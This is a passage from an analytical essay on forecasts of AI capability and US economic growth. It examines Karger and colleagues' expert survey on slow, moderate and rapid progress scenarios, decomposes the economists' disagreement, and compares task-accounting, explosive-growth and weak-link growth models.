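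Getting this forecast right is also weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI. If someone who expects fast progress gave a 90% chance of no visible effect on GDP by 2026, and someone who expects slow progress gave 98%, then seeing no effect favours the second person by a factor of only 98/90, or about 1.09. Forecasts for 2030 will be a much better test, because the two views lead to different predictions for that year.

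### Which conditions for 2030 has AI already met?

Karger and colleagues' scenarios for the end of 2030 are another way to check the pace. A capability counts if some AI system can do the task about as reliably as people who do it for a living, and at no more than the cost of a suitable professional working for the same time.

| Area | Moderate scenario | Rapid scenario | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
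| Software | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Moderate is close for well-specified jobs |
| Research | Fast but incremental advances, for example in solar cells | Years of work in days to months, producing game-changing technologies | Rapid in parts of mathematics, but not for technologies |
| Business projects | Reliably runs projects lasting several days | Runs a film studio as well as a highly competent CEO | Neither looks met |
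| Creative work | A novel that a mainstream publisher would release | A novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize | Unclear, since it depends on taste |
| Driving | Robotaxis that go anywhere a human driver can | 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road | Both look far off |
| Housework | Makes coffee and does the dishes in any American home | The same anywhere in the world, plus fixing the plumbing | Both look far off |

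The slow scenario's software condition, that AI can do about half of the freelance jobs that take eight hours, appears to be met. On METR's curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours completes eight-hour tasks 80% to 91% of the time. It would complete only half of five-day tasks, not "almost all" of them. To complete 95%, it would need a 50% horizon of roughly 300 to 1,200 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, models would reach that range between autumn 2027 and spring 2028.

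However, freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, and Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for everyday work at OpenAI and Google is about ten minutes. If so, even the slow scenario's condition might not be met. METR's tests of work that needs judgement suggest the same.

In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely finds novel solutions to difficult problems. But the rapid scenario's examples are bespoke cancer cures and materials that revolutionise energy storage, which both require laboratory work. Cures must also be tested in patients, which takes time.

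Even the Navier–Stokes solution fails the definition's cost test if the definition is read literally. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that the solution took up to 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars of computing. If the computing cost $10 million, the same money would pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for about 67 years. But no mathematician had solved the problem, so comparing costs makes more sense for routine work than for discoveries.

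Reliability is probably the bigger obstacle. Karger and colleagues also asked about a household robot that succeeds at chores in more than 99% of attempts, and people expect similar reliability from a bookkeeper, whereas METR's usual success thresholds are 50% and 80%. The evidence on robots is indirect but consistent. Metaculus forecasters in late 2025 did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, and in METR's 2025 comparison, progress was far slower in self-driving than in software.

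AI in December 2026 therefore doesn't match any of the three descriptions. A panel that had to vote today might pick "slow" if its members cared most about robots, or "moderate" if they cared most about software and research. Four years remain before the actual vote, and the software conditions for moderate progress could be met in less than two.

### How much a two-year record can tell us

All five outcomes in Todd's comparison with LEAP either exceeded the typical forecast or were about to. If the questions were independent and each outcome had an even chance of landing above the median, this would happen once in 32 times. But the questions aren't independent, because one good model can raise test scores, time horizons and revenue together. For n normally distributed outcomes with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the chance that all of them exceed their medians is

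1 / (n + 1)

With five questions, that is one in six. The forecasters may have had a real bias, or a single surprise, the success of reasoning models, may have affected all five questions. The 2022 tournament helps distinguish between these explanations because it shows the same bias in an earlier period.

Benchmarks also make progress look faster than it is across all work. Their designers choose problems that current models fail but that somebody can solve and a computer can usually check. Reinforcement learning works best on problems like these. Nobody has a comparable set of scored forecasts for work such as managing a team or caring for a patient.

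It's also unclear how much an error in a short-term forecast should change a long-term one. In summer 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to take more than five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. If the panel's dates are all about four years too late, its median for AGI would move from 2050 to 2046. If AI is instead progressing at least four times as fast as the panel thinks, the remaining 24 years would shrink to six or fewer, and the median would be 2032 or earlier. The first correction assumes that progress jumped once, and the second that it will stay faster than the panel expects. The FrontierMath result is consistent with both. Because it came from a test with checkable answers, it is also weak evidence about the parts of AGI that have no such test.

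## What economists forecast under slow, moderate and rapid progress

Growth forecasts for 2026 could be right without anyone having to judge how very capable AI would affect the economy, but Karger and colleagues asked economists about that directly. The median economist forecasts 2.5% annual growth for the US economy up to 2030, rising only to 3.3% if AI is better than people at most tasks by then. In the same scenario, the median forecast for the late 2040s is 3.5%. Because growth is only slightly higher under rapid progress in these forecasts, changing the probability of rapid progress would barely change the overall growth forecast. Whether 3.5% is the right figure for a world with rapid progress matters much more.

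### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Experts earned $100 an hour. Karger and colleagues offered prizes for the best explanations but not for accuracy, so participants had less incentive than LEAP's panelists to forecast accurately.

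Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 (3%) completed the survey, and the researchers removed 26 of them for not meeting their criteria. The final sample includes only two of the many well-known economists invited, a group that included Nobel laureates. The economists who took part were younger than those invited and more often European. North Americans made up 35% of participants, compared with 55% of those invited.

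Karger and colleagues corrected for this by weighting the economists' answers by experience and continent. Weighting by continent alone would count each North American's answer about 1.6 times. The weights lowered the growth forecasts slightly. They can't correct for differences of opinion about AI, and an economist who spends a working day forecasting its effects may well take it more seriously than most colleagues do.

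The researchers also checked that each person's answers were consistent. The probabilities of the three scenarios had to add up to 100%, and nobody could expect, for example, at least 3% growth in every scenario but 2% overall. People whose answers failed a check could revise them, and the researchers discarded some answers that stayed inconsistent. These revisions and exclusions didn't change the combined forecasts much.

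### Three versions of AI in 2030

The scenarios cover research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and resolves most customer complaints. In the moderate scenario, a company could replace nearly all of its customer service staff with AI, and factory robots switch between tasks with little reprogramming. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all paralegals and bookkeepers, and factory robots do even the most dexterous work.

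All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely companies use it. A company saves nothing by replacing a worker with an AI that costs the same. The economy gains if AI becomes much cheaper than workers, or if it adds to the total amount of work done. The scenarios don't specify how far either would go, which matters a lot for growth, so participants had to decide for themselves.

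Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. This is clearer than LEAP's original question, which asked what share of the panel would pick each one. On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. The other groups had similar averages, giving rapid progress 12.6% among superforecasters, 16.1% among AI experts and 18.1% among the public. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 17% to 60%.

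### Growth in each scenario

The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth in real US GDP.

| Group and period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters, 2025–2029 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Public, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
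| Economists, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters, 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Public, 2045–2049 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

The economists' 2.5% is optimistic compared with most other forecasts. Karger and colleagues collected nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029. Eight are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's is 2.8%. The two available forecasts for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. Growth of 3.5% would also be fast for a rich country. According to Karger and colleagues, the United States last sustained more than that for a decade from 1992 to 2001.

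The economists are more optimistic but less certain if progress is rapid. Their typical 10th-to-90th percentile range for 2045–2049 is 0.4% to 5.0% overall and 1.0% to 7.0% in the rapid case. AI experts give 2.3% to 9.3% for the rapid case, and a quarter of them have a central forecast of 10% or more. The low end stays low partly because some participants thought rapid progress could also bring social unrest, war or a loss of control over AI.

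The growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are weak evidence of how economists expect very capable AI to affect the economy. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, a year after the forecast period ends, and more than a year of that period had passed when the survey closed. If the economy grew by 2% in 2025, it would need to grow by 3.6% in each of the next four years to average 3.3%. An economist who forecast 3.3% for 2025–2029 could therefore still expect very fast growth in the 2030s.

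The later forecasts avoid this problem but leave a gap of 15 years. Karger and colleagues calculate that rapid progress would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than the economists' overall forecast implies, a difference about as large as all its growth since 2016. They assume that the growth rate changes linearly between the two forecast periods. If growth under rapid progress were instead 7% a year from 2031 to 2040 and then fell back, the economy of 2050 would be around 40% larger than they calculate for rapid progress, which would still be consistent with all the economists' answers. Some participants did expect a temporary boom like the one that followed the spread of the internet, but a much smaller one than in this example.

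### Where the growth would come from

Karger and colleagues also asked about productivity, which helps check the growth forecasts. Total factor productivity has recently grown by about 1.0% a year. The median economist expects growth of 1.2% a year in 2025–2029 and 1.5% in 2045–2049. In the rapid scenario, the forecasts are 2.0% and 2.5%. For comparison, the information technology boom of the late 1990s raised annual productivity growth by about 0.65 percentage points.

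Growth in output can be split up roughly like this:

output growth ≈ growth in hours worked + growth in output per hour

growth in output per hour ≈ total factor productivity growth + contribution of extra capital per hour

If progress is rapid, the median economist expects output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in 2045–2049. Total factor productivity accounts for 2.5 percentage points of this, leaving about 1.5 for additional capital, such as data centres and robots. In the overall forecast, capital accounts for about 1.0. Several economists also wrote that much of AI's contribution would appear as investment rather than higher total factor productivity.

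Output per hour grows faster than the economy, which grows by 3.5% a year, so hours worked would have to fall by about 0.5% a year. That fits the economists' separate forecast that fewer adults would be in the labour force. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians and the productivity figures cover only the business sector. Still, the forecasts are reasonably consistent with each other, so any excess caution about growth is not due to an arithmetic mistake.

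### Why the economists expect so little

The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed to cars and personal computers, which, like electricity, took decades to raise productivity noticeably. Some described a J-curve, in which companies first spend heavily on retraining and new ways of working. The national accounts don't count this spending as investment, so measured productivity looks poor until the benefits arrive.

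The economists expect a delay before AI is widely used. Even if progress is rapid, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper published by the Anthropic Institute, model much faster adoption. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. They assume that AI actually does the work, while Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario assumes only that it could, so this isn't a rival forecast for the rapid scenario.

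Slow adoption explains the low growth forecasts for 2030 much better than those for 2050. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects AI to assist with 62% of work hours by 2050, but still forecasts growth of 3.5%. Other reasons must therefore matter more for the 2050 forecast. Economists mentioned trade wars, climate change, ageing populations, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

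Some of these reasons apply poorly to the rapid scenario. An ageing population slows growth because fewer people can do the work, which matters less if machines can do most of it. Energy and chips are a more serious constraint. Even if AI matches a professional's cost, a company can't run a billion AI workers if there are only enough chips for ten million.

Superforecasters relied most on historical growth, while AI policy researchers were the most likely to mention an investment bubble. Participants whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh the obstacles. A few of them doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, for example because it's unclear whether it would include production in space.

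### How much would a higher chance of rapid progress add?

Weighting the economists' growth figures for 2045–2049 by their average probabilities for the scenarios gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

This is close to the 2.5% that the median economist gave directly. The table changes one part of the calculation at a time.

| Change | Expected growth | Difference in percentage points |
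|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59% | – |
| Rapid progress 50% likely, all taken from slow | 3.13% | +0.54 |
| Rapid progress 50% likely, taken from both others in proportion | 2.97% | +0.38 |
| Rapid progress certain | 3.50% | +0.91 |
| AI experts' probabilities | 2.61% | +0.02 |
| AI experts' growth in each scenario | 3.64% | +1.05 |
| 20% growth if progress is rapid | 4.90% | +2.31 |

Even raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% adds at most about half a percentage point to expected growth, and becoming certain of it adds less than one point. Keeping the chance at 14% but expecting 20% growth in that scenario, instead of 3.5%, adds 2.3 points. Raising growth under rapid progress to about 7.4%, only slightly above the typical economist's 90th percentile, has the same effect as raising the probability to 50%.

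Some models produce annual growth of around 20% or more, which would be extraordinary. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, and 12 of them are below three percentage points. The other two come from a model by Korinek and Suh, in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth reaches about 18%, and a model by Epoch AI, which gives 30% by 2035. Ege Erdil, who led the work on Epoch AI's model, does not expect growth that fast so soon.

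Each change also increases the effect of the other. With the economists' growth figures, each additional percentage point of probability on rapid progress adds about 0.01 points to expected growth. If rapid progress means 20% growth, each adds about 0.18 points. Someone who accepts both the 50% probability and the 20% growth would expect growth of around 11%. News about AI capabilities should therefore change the growth forecasts of people who expect rapid progress to cause explosive growth far more than those of the typical economist.

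Economists on the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, which provides a rough check. Their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, yet the median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.5% in both groups. For the late 2040s, the LEAP economists' median was higher, at 3.0%, but they also expected about half a percentage point more growth in every scenario. Within the main survey, too, economists who gave rapid progress a higher probability than most had only slightly higher growth forecasts.

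These calculations use medians to approximate means. This probably doesn't matter much for the economists. A common rule of thumb estimates the mean by weighting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles by 30%, 40% and 30%. For growth under rapid progress, that gives 3.8% instead of 3.5%, which adds only 0.04 points to the total. The approximation is worse for AI experts. Combining their median growth forecasts with their average probabilities gives 3.7%, but their median overall forecast is 3.0%. The rule of thumb also misses small chances of extreme growth. For example, a 5% chance of 30% growth under rapid progress adds more than a point to a forecaster's mean for that scenario without necessarily changing any of the three percentiles.

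### Splitting up the uncertainty

Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts into four parts to find out whether economists disagree more about how fast AI will progress or about what it will do to the economy.

They fitted a probability distribution to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the overall growth forecast and once for the rapid scenario. They had not asked for full ranges in the slow and moderate scenarios, so they merged these two and worked out what each economist's other answers implied. If an economist gives rapid progress a probability p, expects growth of m overall and expects growth of m_R if progress is rapid, then expected growth without rapid progress must be

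(m − p × m_R) / (1 − p)

The variance is calculated in a similar way. The result is sometimes negative, which is impossible, and the researchers dropped those answers. This tends to happen when someone gives rapid progress a high probability and a wide range of outcomes but gives a narrow range overall, so the dropped answers may have come disproportionately from people who think the rapid scenario matters a lot.

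The next step is to pool the distributions, which amounts to drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's distribution for the scenario. The growth rate drawn can vary because economists are unsure about growth within a scenario, disagree about that growth, are unsure which scenario will happen, or disagree about how likely each scenario is.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. A thinks rapid progress is 40% likely and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. B thinks it is 10% likely and expects 6% and 2.4%. On average, rapid progress has a probability P of 25%. Mean growth is 7.6% with rapid progress, where A counts for more because A thinks it more likely, and 2.24% without it. The gap between them, Δ, is 5.36 points. The scenarios then contribute

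P × (1 − P) × Δ² = 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² ≈ 5.4

out of a total variance of about 6.0. The part that comes from disagreement about the probability is

Var(p) × Δ² = 0.15² × 5.36² ≈ 0.65

because each forecaster is 15 points away from the average probability. The table compares this example with the real economists.

| Source of variance in growth | Invented example | Economists, 2025–2029 | Economists, 2045–2049 |
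|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's uncertainty within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each forecaster's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about the scenario's probability | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists disagree mostly about how fast the economy would grow within a given scenario. This accounts for roughly 50 times as much of the variance in their forecasts as disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. Karger and colleagues found the same pattern for labour force participation and wealth inequality, and in the other groups of forecasters.

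Nearly all of the between-scenario variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, and only about a twentieth of it comes from disagreement between economists. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on a popular economics blog, highlighted a statement that wrongly attributes the between-scenario variance, which is only 5.2% of the total, to disagreement about AI capabilities.

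Merging the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about capabilities, but probably not much. Suppose economists' probabilities for slow progress have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Growth in 2025–2029 differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so this disagreement would contribute about (0.3 × 0.6)² ≈ 0.03 to a total variance of 2.2, or 1.5%. Counting that 1.5% as disagreement about capabilities rather than economic effects would still leave economic effects as by far the larger source of variance.

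### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

The result contradicts Tom Cunningham, the economist who collected the 14 estimates. Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On that view, economists would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do and when.

The comparison with AI experts seems to count against Cunningham. AI experts give the three scenarios almost the same probabilities as economists do, but expect much more growth in each one. Swapping the two groups' probabilities changes expected growth by 0.02 points, while swapping their growth forecasts changes it by more than one point.

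The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Suppose two economists both assume rapid progress until then and agree completely about how AI affects growth. One expects AI to stop improving in 2031 and forecasts 3% growth for the late 2040s. The other expects superintelligence by 2035 and forecasts 10%. They disagree only about AI, but the method would count this as disagreement about economics because both forecasts assume the same scenario. The slow scenario has the same problem, since progress could be slow until 2030 and very fast afterwards.

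The forecasts for 2025–2029 don't have this weakness, but they can't settle the question either, because the period ends before the scenario's AI has to exist. That leaves little time for different views of AI to produce different growth forecasts.

The difference in expected growth between the scenarios also matters. The variances imply that the economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth in 2025–2029. With a difference that small, disagreement about the probability of rapid progress could never account for more than 5.1% of the variance, even if some economists were certain it would happen and the rest were certain it wouldn't. If they all expected rapid progress to add 18 points, their existing disagreement about its probability would contribute a variance of about 2.3, compared with the roughly 0.36 that disagreement about growth within the scenarios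 contributes now. Cunningham's claim could therefore be true of people who expect explosive growth from very capable AI but false of the economists in this survey. Karger and colleagues also cap growth at 10% when they pool the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers don't dominate, which makes it harder to see in the results whether some respondents expect explosive growth.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have pictured different kinds of AI within the same scenario. In the rapid scenario, some might have pictured AI that just meets the description, and others AI that goes far beyond it. The researchers think the effect was limited because the participants' written reasons show a consistent pattern. Those who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. This consistency is reassuring about the decomposition,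 but the pattern makes the 3.5% harder to interpret. If economists pictured robots lagging behind when they answered the question about rapid progress, they based their forecast on a less capable technology than the scenario describes.

Some economists may not have seriously imagined the AI in the scenario. In *Taking AGI Literally* (April 2026), Cunningham describes working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham now thinks this might happen and that "things would go bananas" if it did. An economist who changed their mind in the same way could raise their forecast from 3.5% to a far higher number without learning anything new about AI or economics.

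A better test would describe how capable, expensive and numerous AI systems are in both 2030 and 2040, and ask for growth forecasts for every five-year period up to 2050. If economists still disagreed as much after reading the same detailed description, it would be much harder to attribute their disagreement to different assumptions about AI.

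## Why growth models disagree about the same technology

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from an extra 0.07 percentage points a year to total economic growth of 30% a year. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about AI's capabilities. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the low estimates consider only models of roughly GPT-4's ability, while the high ones assume AGI and recursive self-improvement. But economists who assume the same very capable AI still get different estimates, mainly because they disagree about how much the work AI can't do will limit growth in the rest of the economy.

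### Counting tasks and savings

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate. The method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) is called task accounting, and it rests on a result known as Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 5% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, productivity in the whole economy rises by about 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. For AI, the formula is

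productivity gain = share of GDP in tasks where using AI pays × average cost saving in those tasks

Each of these factors is the product of two numbers. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence and got an estimate almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could speed up | 19.9% | 60% |
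| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.70% | 6.8% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The published version of Acemoglu's paper has a slightly lower average saving, so its total is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%.

Three of Acemoglu's inputs hold AI at about its level in the early 2020s. The 19.9% comes from a study of the tasks that 2023 language models could speed up. The 27% is the average result of two early experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professionals using ChatGPT. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that AI won't get any cheaper.

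Aghion and Bunel change all three. They assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which makes AI worthwhile for half of the exposed tasks within ten years. They also include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%. Their 60% figure for exposure is the biggest change and accounts for about half of the difference between the two results on a logarithmic scale. It is also the least well supported, because it comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require and measures a share of tasks, not of GDP. Their estimate is 0.07 points a year with the lowest value they consider for every input and 1.24 with the highest.

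Acemoglu's assumption about use already looks too low. He assumes that after ten years AI will be profitable to use in tasks worth 4.6% of GDP, but according to Todd's comparison of forecasts and outcomes, people were already doing 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025. A share of tasks isn't a share of GDP, and some of that help was probably trivial, but it would be surprising if use stopped growing at that level.

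The OECD's economists apply the formula industry by industry. Their first estimate, in *Miracle or Myth* (2024), was that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. The next, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), was 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States. This second estimate is for growth in output per worker, which is higher because companies also invest more when productivity rises. They assume that AI makes people 30% more productive at exposed tasks, which make up 50% to 80% of the tasks in industries such as finance and software, and 10% to 30% in farming, mining and construction.

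The OECD's range comes mostly from different assumptions about how many companies will adopt AI. Filippucci and colleagues count only companies that use AI in their core business, and project that 30% to 60% of American companies will do so by 2034. The slow case assumes that AI spreads as electricity did, the medium case as computers and the internet did, and the fast case as mobile phones did. If AI raises productivity by 30% on exposed tasks, half of all tasks are exposed, and 60% of companies adopt it, overall productivity rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9% in ten years. An update covering 65 American industries, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), estimates that AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth.

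Other methods mostly give similar estimates. Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate by assuming that AI will match earlier technologies. Electricity raised productivity growth in Europe by 1.3 points a year in the 1920s, and information technology raised it in the United States by 0.8 points around 2000. Jonathan Haskel uses past investment in software and other intangible assets to project that AI will add up to one point a year in the United States, according to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*. *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers applied the accounting framework that Acemoglu used to data on Claude use and got 0.7 to 1.8 points. The highest estimate of this kind that Haskel and Corrado cite is 3.5 points.

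These gains are also temporary, because they come from moving existing work to a better technology. As Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, an invention such as the light bulb raises growth only until everyone who wants one has one. Output per hour then stays higher, but its growth returns to the earlier rate. Growth can stay higher for much longer if an invention also helps people invent other things, as the microscope did.

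Acemoglu's estimate leaves this out almost entirely. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this omission the biggest problem with his paper, and argues that even a mild change, such as more fields of science making discoveries with deep learning, could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel make the same omission and say so. Task accounting is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how much a given year's AI will add as companies adopt it, but it does not forecast what happens if AI becomes able to do most work, including research.

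### When machines can do all the work

Explosive growth becomes possible when AI can fully replace workers, because investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, work through several cases. If machines do all the work of producing goods, but people still do the research, then

growth = g + s × A − δ

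Here g is the growth rate of productivity, s is the share of output that people invest, A is the yearly output of one unit of machinery, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. Suppose g is 1%, s is 20% and δ is 5%. If machines worth $1 million produce $400,000 a year, about the ratio of output to capital in the American economy today, growth is 4%. If they produce $1 million a year, growth is 16%, and if they produce $1.7 million, it is 30%.

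Full automation therefore doesn't produce explosive growth by itself. With full automation, growth becomes explosive if machines quickly produce enough to cover the cost of replacing them, or if productivity keeps rising. Each increase in productivity permanently raises the growth rate, so continued increases raise it without limit, though it is finite on any given date.

If AI also does the research, growth can become infinite on a fixed date, because more output pays for more machines and more machines produce more ideas. This can happen even if people still do some of the tasks. When tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily, with an elasticity of 1, the condition is

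(η × β) / ((1 − α) × (1 − φ)) > 1

where α is the share of production tasks that machines do and β is the share of research tasks. A 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises output by η%. The value of φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones, and it is negative if ideas get harder to find. With η at 1 and φ at −2, a value based on how much harder research has become in the past, growth explodes once machines do more than three-quarters of the tasks in both production and research. With φ at 0, half is enough. But if tasks are harder to substitute, with an elasticity below 1, Aghion and colleagues find that machines have to do all of them.

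Other work on explosive growth relies on similar conditions. According to Karger and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek's 2023 review of the theory finds that growth could accelerate without limit if AI automates both production and research. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument requires AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. Investment could then add AI workers as well as machines, and if doubling both also brings new ideas, output more than doubles. They give explosive growth by 2100 about even odds if such AI exists, and don't go higher because regulation, physical limits and problems with controlling AI could all prevent it.

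Epoch AI's GATE model, which produced the figure of 30% growth by 2035, also accounts for the cost of automating work. Investment in computing power increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Growth explodes if AI takes over tasks fast enough for this feedback to outweigh the shortage of people to do the remaining tasks. When that happens depends heavily on how much effective compute full automation requires, which nobody knows.

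Aghion and colleagues also list reasons why the explosion might not happen. Good ideas may run out, and in their comparison of research to fishing, AI might help the fishermen but "would not change what is in the pond". Research by AI also has the bottlenecks described earlier. Natural laws may limit essential processes, as they limit the efficiency of power plants. Companies might invest less in research if competitors could make each invention obsolete almost at once.

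### The weakest link

The most influential argument against explosive growth is that an economy's least productive essential task limits its total output. Economists often illustrate this with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although nearly everything else worked. Similarly, unlimited legal advice is of little use to a builder who can't find an electrician.

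The CES function, which described research labour and computing power earlier, makes this precise. Take an economy with two equally weighted halves, A and B, and an elasticity of 0.5:

output = 2AB / (A + B)

The two halves, A and B, both start at 1, so output is 1. If AI makes A unlimited, output approaches 2B. Output therefore doubles if the workers in A stay there or stop working. If they all move to B and are as good at the work as the people already there, B doubles and output quadruples. Spread over ten years, the doubling adds about 7% a year to growth and the quadrupling about 15%. This extra growth then ends, unless AI starts on B.

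Less extreme progress still produces much of that gain. If AI makes work in A ten times as productive, output rises 1.8-fold when workers stay where they are and 2.3-fold when they move to where they add most to output.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this reasoning to estimate how much very capable AI would add to the American economy. Software is about 2% of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would make the country only 2% richer. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work in unlimited quantity. Workers earn about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. The table shows the result for three elasticities and adds a case in which every displaced worker moves to the remaining jobs and does them equally well.

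| Elasticity | Output, workers stay put | Extra growth a year over ten years | Output, workers move | Extra growth a year over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.8% | 1.5 times | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 4.1% | 2 times | 7.2% |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 13% | 4.7 times | 17% |

The same AI adds anywhere from under 2% to 17% a year, depending on the elasticity of substitution between tasks and on whether workers move to other jobs, neither of which is a matter of AI capability. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity between tasks, and cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the similar but not identical elasticity between capital and labour. Assuming that everyone moves is too optimistic, since a programmer can't become a good nurse or electrician in a week, but assuming that nobody moves is too pessimistic for a period as long as ten years.

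### How fast the weak links disappear

A one-off calculation leaves out the possibility that AI keeps taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. In one version, machines improve about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American business since 1950, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, the gap is 9.5 points across the whole economy, as it is in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

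If the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes in the model when

(h + x / (1 − σ)) / G > 1

where h is the yearly growth in people's own productivity at a task, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, σ is the elasticity between tasks and G is initial economic growth. Jones and Tonetti set h at 0.5%, σ at 0.3 and G at 3%, so the threshold for x is about 1.75% a year. In their data, x is 1.7% for American business and 4% for the computer industry.

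The slow version is therefore just below the threshold. Growth would eventually rise to 19% a year, but so slowly that people alive today would hardly notice. Two economists who agree on this model could describe its result as "2.5% growth" or "nearly explosive growth", depending on the date they have in mind.

It's hard to know how far to trust these inputs. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". They found that if the true rate of automation is half their estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improve in American business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. In that case, we could learn very little from the historical data about how fast machines improve.

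Automation in the fast version may also be too slow for the rapid scenario. If AI took over half of the remaining human tasks in ten years, x would be nearly 7%, well above the computer industry's 4%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar objection to a talk by Charles Jones. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case, because he expects automation to happen much earlier. Both accept that weak links slow growth, but they disagree about how long the links will last.

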